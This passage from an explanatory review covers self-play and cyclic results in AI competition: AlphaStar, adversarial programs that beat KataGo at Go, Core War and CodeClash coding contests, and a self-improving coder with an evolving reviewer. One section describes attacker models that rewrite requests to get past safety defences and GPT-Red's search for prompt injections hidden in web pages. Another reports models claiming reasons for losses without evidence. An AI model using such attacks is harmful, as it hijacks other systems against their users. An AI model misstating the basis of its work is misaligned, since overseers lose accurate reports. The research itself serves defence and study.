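The rebuilt AlphaStar still won most of its games, but it won only about 1% against at least one player. The original trained for longer and with much more computing power, so its worst win rate may have been higher.

Huang and colleagues then ran the test that AlphaStar's online games had not included. Three professionals each played 20 games against a version of ROA-Star trained for 50 days, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star won 12 games against one professional and 10 against each of the other two. Its win rate was highest at the start and fell as the professionals learned how it played.

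The researchers conclude that nobody found a strategy that could consistently beat ROA-Star. The totals don't show the full decline in its results. ROA-Star won a best-of-five match against each player, so it won at least three of the first five games. Against the two players it drew with overall, it therefore won at most seven of the last 15. Fifteen games are too few to distinguish that result from an even match, but ROA-Star's frozen strategy lost its early lead to opponents who could adapt.

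### How the choice of partners shapes a player

Agents can remain exploitable after league training. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that league training made agents for the fighting game Street Fighter more robust than a network trained without it, but newly trained exploiters still succeeded against the league's best agent about 94% of the time.

*Alpha-Kitten* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) shows how much a league's results depend on the opponents it contains. Its agents played Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Those that kept practising against fixed outside opponents became the hardest for a random player, a rule-based program and two language models to beat. But against other trained agents, their average rank was 17.7 out of 20. The outside opponents had prepared them well for weak or unusual play but poorly for strong play.

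Which agent ranks best in that game also depends on how wins are counted. When 50 agents played one another, the one that won the most games ranked eighth by the number of opponents it beat. Similarly, Grok 4 came third at poker with a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Among the top 20 agents, 15% of trios formed a cycle, below the 25% expected if the winners were random.

Other recent systems use smaller leagues. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) keeps one fixed strong opponent and at most eight past versions of the learner. It chooses among them with AlphaStar's x(1 − x) weighting, except for 10% of games, which it spreads equally. When it needs space, it usually discards the version that the learner beats most often. This saves computing power, but makes it hard to detect if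 the learner later forgets how to beat a discarded version.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains a poker player against a league of its own past versions and deliberately flawed players. The flawed players let it practise exploiting mistakes, which an equilibrium strategy often does not do. In the programming game Core War, language models have also improved programs by pitting them against past champions.

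### Language models as attackers and defenders

Researchers now use self-play to train language models to resist harmful requests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrote requests to get past the defender's safeguards, while the defender had to refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones that looked suspicious.

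When the researchers trained only the attacker, against a defender that never changed, one tactic came to make up 86.3% of its attacks. When both sides learned together, no tactic exceeded 30%. Phages that evolved on unchanging bacteria became specialists, much as the attacker did against the fixed defender.

Training both sides also improved the defence. On one set of disguised harmful requests, a Qwen model gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time before this training. That fell to 50.5% after training against fixed attacks and to 37.2% after self-play. Both methods included some additional training to preserve ordinary conversation.

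Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at equilibrium would give a safe response to any request, as judged by the model that scores the answers. The disc game shows why self-play may never reach equilibrium, and the trained model had not reached it. An attack method that plans over several conversation turns still succeeded against it 66% of the time, down from 76% before training.

OpenAI's GPT-Red searches for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as a web page to hijack a language model that reads it. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained the attacker against a population of varied defenders that were learning at the same time, so that it wouldn't specialize in one defender's quirks. They rewarded the defenders for completing their original task as well as for resisting the attack, so that the defenders couldn't win by doing nothing.

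GPT-Red found attacks that worked on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. This fits an arms race better than a cycle, as with phages that can still infect the oldest bacteria. But the earlier models had less training against such attacks, so beating them is a fairly easy test. A clearer sign of cycling would be a newer defender that was vulnerable to an old attack its predecessors had learned to resist.

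## Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

One program beats the best Go programs but loses to amateurs, so Go players cannot simply be ranked by strength. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The best programs beat professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and upsets across such wide gaps are rare.

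### Training against a single opponent

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself, using the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one AI chip. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure search in "visits" per move, and about 64 visits are enough to make a recent version of KataGo superhuman.

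Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, replaced self-play with what they call victim-play. Their adversary program played only against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary at first played at random and would have lost every game to full-strength KataGo, so the researchers trained it against an early version, then against stronger ones as it improved.

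A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

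The researchers repeated the training against the patched program and found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary lets KataGo form a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to defend the ring and loses the game when it is captured. For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

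More search helps KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by ten percentage points or more. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware, so hardly anyone could use that much search as a defence.

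The adversary is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the three form a cycle. The adversary also did badly against a much earlier version of KataGo, which the later version would presumably beat. It is therefore extremely specialized, and training it took a lot of computing power, 14% as much as training KataGo.

Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but an opponent that loses to amateurs shouldn't win any. People can exploit the weakness far more reliably. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without computer help. The researcher even won after giving the program a nine-stone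 head start, an advantage that would almost never let a professional lose to anybody.

### Three defences and their new attackers

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games against one using 4,096 visits. The extra training gained fewer wins than the original attack had for the same computing power, so the defence had made KataGo harder to beat.

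Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and added two of their own. They considered Go a favourable case. The programs are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a person can easily explain to a novice how to defend the ring. They trained new adversaries against each defended program:

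| Defended program | New adversary's method | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last round's adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
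| Network with a different design | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" was a new weakness in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back. The rules forbid this recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so the adversary rescues a group that had seemed dead. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves that this rule forbids. The adversary needed only 6% as much computing power as the program it beat, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

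More search also helped against the ring that beat the December 2023 network. According to *Beyond the Board*, that adversary's win rate fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. But the larger ring still beat the May 2024 network in most games at 65,536 visits, even though Wu had already added examples of both the gift and the previous ring to KataGo's training.

The second defence repeated the contest over nine rounds. In each round, the defender trained until it reliably beat the latest adversary, playing 18% of its games against that adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained to beat the improved defender. Within this series, the results look like an arms race between bacteria and phages, in that later defenders could generally beat all the earlier adversaries, and later adversaries did well against earlier defenders. The defenders could still beat earlier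 adversaries partly because their training data included games from every previous round.

That progress didn't protect the final defender from an adversary outside the series. Tseng and colleagues trained one from an early copy of the original adversary, without playing it against the intermediate defenders. It used less than 5% of the final defender's computing power and won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did help. The last adversary in the series, which had trained for longer, still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

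Finding attacks was the bottleneck in this method, taking 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. Rings can differ in size, position and the shape of the group inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, but what the defenders learned about one ring didn't carry over smoothly to the next. Training also gives an adversary no incentive to find a second kind of ring once the first one wins, so the defender learns from only a few examples over nine rounds.

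The third defence tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. It played at about the level of the best humans and won two of three games against professionals, but lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it. The original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits.

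Because convolution is not the only cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes. A program that trains only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose a mistake. They consider training against a varied population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, more promising, but did not test it.

More recently, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, by Ju, Wu and colleagues, compared a purely convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. The original adversary played 24 openings that already contained a ring, 30 times each, and beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the mixed one in 24%. Both networks had learned from a million human games instead of self-play, so self-play can't be the only way to acquire this weakness. Games between good human players, like self-play games,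 probably contain too few rings for a network to learn from. But both networks were small, and the adversary didn't have to create the ring itself.

A mixed design might therefore help, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and the earlier defences also did well against old adversaries. By August 2026, the KataGo project had released a transformer-based network that AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* describes as stronger, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. That claim is about ordinary games and does not show how the network would do against an opponent trained to beat it. Every defence that has faced a newly trained adversary has lost a substantial share of games to it, at least at some superhuman level of search.

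### Splitting results into ratings and cycles

We can't tell from one cycle in Go how cyclic the game is overall. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) uses a method that splits any set of results into a part that ratings can explain and a part made up of cycles.

Suppose A beats B by 4 points, B beats C by 4 and A beats C by 5. With three players, each one's rating is the sum of its margins divided by three. A gets (4 + 5)/3 = 3, B gets 0 and C gets −3. The cyclic part comes from adding the margins round the circle, from A against B to B against C to C against A, and dividing by three:

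(4 + 4 − 5)/3 = 1

Each result is then the difference between two ratings plus the cyclic part:

| Pair | Margin | Rating part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| B against C | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| C against A | −5 | −6 | +1 |

A is the best player and C the worst, so there is no cycle in who beats whom. The cyclic part only makes A's win over C smaller than expected from their ratings. If the cyclic part rose from 1 to 7 and the ratings stayed the same, A would beat B by 10, B would beat C by 10 and C would beat A by 1. So even when three players can be ranked, their results may have a cyclic part that nobody notices.

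Cebra and Strang compare the two parts by adding up the squares in each. In the table, the cyclic part contributes 3 out of 57, or about 5%. With the larger cyclic part, its share is 147 out of 201, or 73%. They use the fact that three players can form a cycle only if this share is more than a third. With more players, the same method finds the ratings that best fit all the margins and treats the rest as cyclic.

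If KataGo, an amateur and the adversary each beat one of the other two by the same margin, all three would have the same rating and their results would be entirely cyclic. In most real competitions, ratings account for much more of the results. Tennis players form far fewer cycles than chance would produce, and 20 strains of soil bacteria had a strong ranking. Cebra and Strang add that cycles in voters' preferences are possible but strikingly rare.

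### Does cycling fade with skill?

One possible explanation for this order is the spinning-top hypothesis, which holds that cycling narrows as play approaches the best. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that among strong players of games people enjoy, skill matters more than having the right style for a particular opponent.

To measure the width of the top, they calculate the equilibrium mixture of a set of strategies and group the strategies in that mixture as the first cluster. They then remove that cluster and repeat the calculation on the remaining strategies until none are left. In a pure ranking every cluster contains a single strategy, while rock, paper and scissors all belong to the same cluster.

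The researchers found the hypothesised shape in all nine games they examined. Eight were small board games: Go and Quoridor (each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards), Hex (on a 3×3 board), Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and a reversed tic-tac-toe in which completing a line loses. They created players for these with standard search programs, varying how far the programs looked ahead and the random choices they made. They included some players that tried to lose, so that the sample would also cover the bottom of the spinning top. The ninth was StarCraft II, for which they used the players in AlphaStar's league.

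Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 distinct strategies, so a sample of about a thousand players is tiny. The players also came from a few families of search programs, and better search makes such programs choose more similar moves. Some of the narrowing may therefore reflect how the researchers made their players. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge a different bias in the StarCraft data. AlphaStar's first players look as if they were trying to lose, because the later ones had trained to beat them.

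For tic-tac-toe, the researchers also calculated, without sampling, a minimum length for the longest cycle among players who look a given number of moves ahead. This minimum fell rapidly as the players looked further ahead, but longer cycles could remain among skilled players.

Some games don't fit. In Colonel Blotto, the coin-dividing game, the clusters keep growing towards the top. A good player has to vary which areas get the most coins, because an opponent can beat any fixed division. Kuhn poker behaves similarly. Czarnecki and colleagues reply that theorists invented such games for study, while people choose to play games in which practice helps. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about popular games, but it makes the claim less informative about other contests. People didn't choose the rules of war or business for enjoyment, and dividing limited resources among several fronts is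 a large part of both.

Wang and colleagues present their adversary as evidence against the idea that Go becomes more transitive as skill increases. The adversary does break the ranking of players by strength, but it isn't a skilled player by ordinary standards, so it doesn't show that the strongest strategies form cycles with one another. A perfect Go player would also beat it. KataGo is evidently further from perfect play than its results against people suggested.

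The adversary shows how much the measured shape depends on which strategies are in the sample. With only KataGo and an amateur, the method finds two clusters of one strategy each, with KataGo at the top. Once the adversary is added, the equilibrium uses all three strategies, so they form a single cluster and the amateur moves up to KataGo's level. The amateur plays no better than before, but moves up because it beats the adversary, which beats KataGo.

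### Why similar rivals form a ranking

Cebra and Strang explain the order differently. They describe each competitor by a set of numerical traits and assume that small changes in these traits have small, smooth effects on the results. As competitors become more similar, the cyclic part of their results usually shrinks faster than the rating part.

Take three rock-paper-scissors players who all choose rock about 80% of the time, with a win worth one point and a loss costing one:

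| Player | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards rock | 84% | 8% | 8% |
| Leans towards paper | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Leans towards scissors | 78% | 8% | 14% |

These players can be ranked, even though rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a game without a ranking. The paper-leaner beats the rock-leaner by an average of 46 points per 1,000 rounds, the rock-leaner beats the scissors-leaner by 46, and the paper-leaner beats the scissors-leaner by 80. Against opponents who mostly choose rock, playing extra paper gains points and playing extra scissors loses them.

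Near an equal mix, the same small differences produce a circle. The figures below are points per 1,000 rounds:

| What the players have in common | Differences between them | Largest rating gap | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% rock, 10% paper, 10% scissors | As above | 84 | 3.6 |
| 80% rock, 10% paper, 10% scissors | Half as large | 42 | 0.9 |
| One third of each | As above | 0 | 3.6 |
| One third of each | Half as large | 0 | 0.9 |

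Halving the differences between players halves the rating gaps but quarters the cyclic part, because a rating gap depends on how far a player departs from the common mix, while the cyclic part depends on one player's departure multiplied by another's. When the common mix is one third of each move, no small change improves a player's results against the typical player, so there are no rating gaps and only the cyclic part remains.

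Cebra and Strang prove a general version of this. As the spread of the competitors' traits, κ, shrinks, the squared rating part shrinks in proportion to κ² and the squared cyclic part at least as fast as κ⁴, and the chance that the group contains any cycle falls to zero. The result requires that some small change would still be an improvement against the typical competitor. This condition fails at an interior equilibrium, such as the equal mix in rock-paper-scissors, where both parts can shrink at the same rate and cycles can survive however similar the competitors become. With only one trait, though, competitors approach a ranking even at such an equilibrium.

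Selection often produces the similarity that the proof requires. Cebra and Strang study the replicator equation with mutation added. If the population settles around a single best type, its variance without mutation falls roughly in inverse proportion to time. Mutation keeps the variance from shrinking to zero. Whether a ranking emerges therefore depends on where the population settles and, without mutation, also on how fast it gets there. If it approaches an interior equilibrium too quickly, the rating gaps disappear along with the variety, and the cycles can persist.

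This seems a better explanation than skill alone for both me-too markets and families of related programs, because it doesn't require anyone to be good at the game.

### Rivals that no rating covers

By July 2026, volunteers had run about two million rating games for KataGo's public training project. The project uses a variety of networks for these games "to avoid rock-paper-scissors", but warns that the ratings might still be slightly inflated because the networks play only one another. The variety protects against cycles among networks that mostly learned from the same games, but it can't reveal a weakness that they all share and none of them exploits.

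A rating also makes a prediction about opponents a player has never met. The usual Elo formula gives the weaker player an expected score of

1/(1 + 10^(gap/400))

If KataGo were rated 2,000 points above the adversary, the formula would predict that the adversary wins about one game in 100,000. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary won 973 games in 1,000. The formula works well among ordinary players because their results depend mostly on the difference in their ratings, but this need not be true for an opponent that plays differently from all of them.

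Cebra and Strang's proof doesn't cover such an opponent either, because it concerns competitors close to a common type, and the adversary is far from any type that KataGo had practised against. Cebra and Strang mention this case as an example of how the choice of competitors can hide cycles. When rivals are similar, they are easy to rank but leave large parts of the game unexplored, so a long record against them is weak evidence about an opponent with a different approach. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited either of its weaknesses before they trained a program to look for them.

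KataGo's network was also frozen while it played each adversary. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating the program while an opponent is still learning to exploit it. Since a defender can learn to resist a known attack with little training, such a program might lose only until it had done so. An attacker would keep winning if it could switch to a new kind of ring faster than the defender learned to resist the last one.

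## Programs that language models rewrite to beat each other

Unlike KataGo's frozen network, a game-playing program can change between contests with the help of a language model. The model reads the program's code and writes a new version, which then plays on its own. Researchers can let both sides change this way, freeze one of them, or change the judge.

### Fights inside a computer's memory

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs called warriors try to crash one another. They share a circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells with one instruction in each, and the machine runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. This memory holds both code and data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents or itself. A thread stops if it tries to run an instruction called DAT, and a warrior with no threads left is eliminated. Some warriors scatter DATs through the memory, some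 copy themselves to many places, and others search for opponents before attacking.

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write warriors in rounds, starting from a single warrior. In the first round the model writes a second warrior that beats it, in the next a third that does well against the first two, and so on, with the earlier warriors left unchanged.

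Each round is a small evolutionary process. The system picks a warrior from an archive, prompts the model to improve the warrior's code, and has the new version fight the earlier champions. The archive is a grid that sorts warriors by how many threads they start and how much memory they use, and each cell keeps only the best warrior. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single cell, the system produced weaker warriors, especially in later rounds. The system never gives the model information about how the fights went, so warriors adapt to particular opponents through selection rather than through the model's reasoning.

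A battle between N warriors awards N points at a steady rate, split equally at each moment among the warriors still alive. Two warriors that both survive a duel get 1 point each. If one dies halfway through, it gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5, so a warrior gains both by surviving and by killing early.

### One program for each opponent

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people, with 1,000 attempted improvements per run:

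| Warriors | Result against the 294 human warriors |
|---|---|
| One written by the model without evolution (average) | Beats 1.7% |
| Eight written by the model without evolution, together | Beat 22.1% |
| All the evolved warriors, together | Beat 89.1%, beat or tie 96.3% |
| One evolved warrior (average) | Beats or ties 27.9% |

The combined scores count a human warrior as beaten if at least one warrior in the group beats it, which favors large groups. If each of the 294 evolved warriors had an independent 27.9% chance against every opponent, at least one would almost certainly beat any given opponent. But 11 human warriors beat all of them, so some opponents are hard for every specialist. The 96.3% applies to a player who knows the opponent in advance and can choose from the whole collection, while a player who has to enter one program before knowing the opponent should expect something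 closer to 27.9%.

### Training against old champions

The researchers then ran the loop for many rounds, starting from 96 human-written warriors. They varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face, from only the latest one to the last ten, which was the full history. To measure generality, they had each champion fight 317 human-written warriors one at a time and calculated the share it beat or tied.

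Generality rose over the rounds for every history length, even when each warrior trained against only the latest champion. That kind of training produces no overall improvement in the purely cyclic disc game, so skill in Core War must be largely transitive. One late warrior beat 254 of the 317 human programs and tied with 14. The researchers chose it to show what the method can do, so it is better than a typical champion.

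A longer history mattered more for cycles. Kumar and colleagues found 77% fewer three-way cycles among the champions with the full history than with one past champion. Fictitious self-play helped AlphaStar's league for the same reason. Many of the cycles under the short history may come from the way each search starts. Every round's archive begins with all the earlier champions, but only the latest one serves as an opponent. If an old champion beats the latest, the search starts with a winner, and nothing selects for the skills that developed in between. With the full history, a descendant of that old champion would also have to compete against the warriors that had displaced it.

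Warriors from the 96 runs also became more alike in their behaviour, but not in their code. The researchers described a warrior's behaviour by its scores against all the human opponents, and its code by a numerical summary of the text. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals.

This convergence was weak. It appears only in averages over many runs, and would take an exponential number of rounds to complete if the trend continued. Behaviour also changed less and less within each run, but the method partly guarantees this, because a new champion is one of three opponents in the third round and one of ten in the tenth, so each addition changes the target less. The slowdown is therefore poor evidence that the warriors were approaching an unbeatable strategy. Training a new opponent specifically to beat the final warrior would be a harder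 test, as it was for KataGo.

### When both sides edit their code

In *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), two language models keep revising their programs against each other, whereas old champions in Digital Red Queen can't respond. The paper reports 1,680 tournaments between eight models in six games, including Core War, poker and a snake game. Each tournament has 15 rounds. In every round, each model has up to 30 turns to edit its own files, and then the two programs compete. The models get the game logs but can't see each other's code, and they can carry information over from earlier rounds only through the notes and scripts they leave in their files.

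Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall rating (1389), just ahead of GPT-5 (1360) and o3 (1343), while Qwen3 Coder came last (952). No model led in every game, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fourth in poker. These models all date from 2025. LLM Skirmish, a similar contest in which models write scripts for a real-time strategy game, includes slightly newer models. Claude Opus 4.5 leads it with 85 wins in 100 games.

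Yang and colleagues also had models climb a ladder of human programs, ranked from weakest to strongest. These opponents never change. A model gets seven rounds against each, keeps its code as it climbs, and stops at the first opponent it can't get past. The ladder scores below are the best of five runs:

| Model | Core War rating against models | Core War ladder (264 programs) | RobotRumble rating against models | RobotRumble ladder (58 programs) |
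|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1641 | 205 | 1423 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 1199 | 201 | 1293 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1043 | 233 | 1044 | 54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 926 | 260 | 1092 | 57 |

Yang and colleagues call the ladder results broadly consistent with the main ranking, but for these four models the order is nearly reversed. GPT-5 mini came last of the eight models when they played Core War against each other, but it climbed higher than the other three against human-written programs. Luck may be part of the reason, since one bad match ends a run. Beating a series of fixed programs may also take a different skill from staying ahead of one rival that keeps changing. The ladder qualifies the paper's starkest result, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to win a single round against one expert's program.

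### Busy editors and untidy code

In a typical round, o3 changed about 51 lines, while the Claude models and Qwen3 Coder changed more than 400. Yang and colleagues found no correlation between win rates and the number of files edited, the size of the edits or the number of turns used. With only eight models, they could easily have missed a weak relationship, but more rewriting clearly didn't guarantee better results, since the models that edited heavily ranked both first and last.

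The files also became messier with every round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 per tournament and never used 18 of them after the round it made them in. At the end of one snake tournament it had 52 files, including 13 analysis scripts with similar names, most of which ran the same analysis on different logs. o3 created fewer than five files per tournament. The two models that left the most unused files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, were also the two strongest, so the clutter can't have done much harm within 15 rounds. It might matter more in a project that lasts for years.

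In Core War, the winner of a round differed from the previous round's winner 18.2% of the time when two programs competed and 48.4% of the time when six did. Some of that difference comes from the number of programs alone, because winners picked at random would change half the time with two programs and five times in six with six. The winner changed 36% as often as chance would produce with two programs and 58% as often with six. The remaining difference is partly due to thinner margins. Winners took 28.6% of the points on average in six-program games, compared with 78% in duels, so a small change to any program could change the order.

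### Did the rival improve, or did the edit fail?

Models in CodeClash rarely recovered from a setback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of its rounds overall but less than a third of those that followed a loss. o3's win rate fell from 65% overall to 26% after a loss. After five losses in a row, every model won the next round less than 15% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that models struggle to reconsider a failing strategy.

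But a low comeback rate can come from uneven matchups, without any failure to adapt. Suppose a fixed program plays 70% of its rounds against weak opponents and wins 95% of those, then wins 15% of the rest against strong opponents. It wins 71% overall but only 25% of the rounds that follow a loss, because most of its losses come against strong opponents. Real tournaments in most of the games were similarly lopsided, with one side winning nearly every round. The comeback figures show that models seldom found an edit that turned a losing match around, but not whether a model started losing because its rival improved or because its own program got worse.

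Playing each program's old and new versions against the rival's old and new versions would separate these causes. Say a program wins 60% of its games in round 7 and its next version wins 40% in round 8. If the old version also wins only 40% against the rival's new program, the rival has improved. If the new version also wins only 40% against the rival's old program, the edit made the program worse. Biologists test phages against bacteria from earlier and later dates for much the same reason.

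There is plenty of evidence that careless edits caused some of the damage. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge the records of what each model did, and on a sample of 100 records it agreed with the majority of human judges 88% to 94% of the time. Each model outside the Claude family made edits without support from logs or tests in more than 65% of rounds. In the snake game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave reasons for a loss that it had no evidence for in 46% of rounds, often after reading only the first lines of a log, which didn't reach the deciding moment. It checked that its changes worked more often than any other model, but still in only 56% of rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 each did so in about one round in five.

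o3 came third overall even though almost 80% of its edits had no basis in the evidence it had seen, so poor testing doesn't explain the ranking. Better information about the rival didn't reliably help either. In a separate experiment, three models could read the opponent's code from the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99.3% of rounds and its win rate fell by 1.8 percentage points, while GPT-5 looked in only 12.8% of rounds and gained 7.8 points.

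### Setbacks against opponents that never change

If a program gets worse against frozen opponents, changes in its rivals can't be the cause. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models against frozen opponents, using 12 games from an annual programming contest at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs that contestants had written for them. A model could request up to 128 small matches, with replays, against opponents of its choice, and up to 16 evaluations against the whole field.

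Claude Opus 5.5 wrote programs that came first in six of the 12 games, and no model came first in any of the other six. The length of the rules made a large difference. At least one model came first in five of the six games with the shortest rules, but in only one of the six with the longest. (Claude Opus 5.5 ran in different supporting software from the other models, so its lead may not be entirely its own.)

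Setbacks were common even though the opponents did not change. In a mining and combat game called Dorado, a model named GLM-5.3 raised its program from 41st to 2nd place. Its biggest gain, from 14th to 3rd, came from concentrating its upgrades on two heroes. A four-hero team dropped the program to 46th, and unrestricted use of a sacrifice ability dropped it to 43rd. GLM-5.3 restored its best version each time before trying something else. Across the 12 games, its programs reached first place in four, improved with setbacks in five and got stuck in three.

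Restoring the best-scoring version of a program works well as a safeguard when the opponents are fixed, because its old score still holds. Against a rival that adapts, that version may have earned its score by beating a program the rival has since abandoned, so it has to be retested before it replaces the current one.

Training a model to check its work is not enough to make it win, either. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (Zhang, 2026) describes training a weak model that often submitted broken programs in the snake game. One version learned mainly from examples in which stronger models tested their changes before submitting them. It still lost to the untrained model, with three wins, six losses and three draws in valid rounds. Another version learned from examples that stated what the last result showed, what to do about it and which command to run. It beat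 the untrained model nine rounds to three, with one draw, and beat the version trained on checking 11 to one, with two draws.

The two versions learned from different sets of examples, and each pairing played only one tournament, so the training method may not fully explain the difference in results. The better version lost all 15 rounds to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Checking for errors won't reveal a bad strategy in a program that runs correctly.

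### A judge that changes too

Coding systems that improve themselves need some way to decide which changes to keep. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Practical versions use test results instead of proof, usually from a fixed set of tasks. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let one of the judges improve along with the programs it judges.

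Their system builds a family tree of versions. Each version contains a coder, which solves programming tasks, a reviewer, which judges the coder's work, and a third agent that edits them both. The underlying language model doesn't change, only the software around it. To choose which version to develop further, the system pools a version's results with those of all its descendants:

successes in the family / (successes + failures in the family)

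A version with a mediocre score of its own can therefore be a good parent if its descendants do well.

The search runs in fixed periods. A single frozen reviewer grades every coder during each period, because scores would not be comparable if the reviewer changed after every test. Meanwhile, new reviewers compete on a set of code changes whose correct verdicts are known (the "ground-truth anchor"). At the end of the period, the best new reviewer replaces the current one if it scores higher.

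The comparison allows for luck. A candidate with S correct verdicts and F mistakes is scored at a low quantile, here the 5th percentile, of the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

which describes how good the candidate could plausibly be. A reviewer that got 9 of 10 verdicts right scores about 0.64, while one that got 80 of 100 right scores about 0.73 and would win. There is also a limit to how badly a replacement can go wrong. If every candidate's estimated accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the truth and the system picks the highest estimate, the new reviewer is at most 6 points worse than the old one.

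After replacing a reviewer, the system erases every score that depended on the old one but keeps the results of ordinary software tests. Suppose a lenient reviewer had approved 38 of 40 changes by an old coder, and its stricter successor approves 30 of 40 by a better one. If the old scores remained, the old coder would stay ahead because its reviewer was more lenient. The system regrades old versions only when the search returns to them, and it replaces reviewers at increasingly long intervals. If each interval ends after twice as many evaluations as the last, the total repeated work can't exceed twice the search budget.

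Iacob and colleagues tested the method with GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a set of long software-engineering tasks. The table gives the share of held-out tasks solved, meaning tasks that played no part in the search:

| Coder | Low reasoning effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in standard software | 68.8% | 76.8% | 83.0% |
| Best coder from the search with fixed evaluation | 75.0% | 78.6% | 82.1% |
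| Best coder from the search with an evolving reviewer | 82.1% | 85.7% | 85.7% |

Both searches used low effort, so the gains at medium and high effort suggest the improvements weren't limited to the conditions of the search. But each search ran only once on these tasks, so another pair of runs could produce a larger or smaller gap.

### Why the moving target helped

At equal cost, the two searches had found about equally good coders. The search with fixed evaluation found nothing better after that, while the other kept improving. A fixed judge stops being useful once all the leading versions satisfy it. A stricter judge reveals differences between them again, much as new bacterial defences kept phages evolving.

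This effect depends on erasing the old scores. After a reviewer was replaced, the ranking of the versions changed and never changed back, though the most successful family survived. In a control run that kept the old scores, the rankings before and after the replacement had a correlation of at least 0.90. The new reviewer hardly influenced the search there because the old one's verdicts still outweighed its own.

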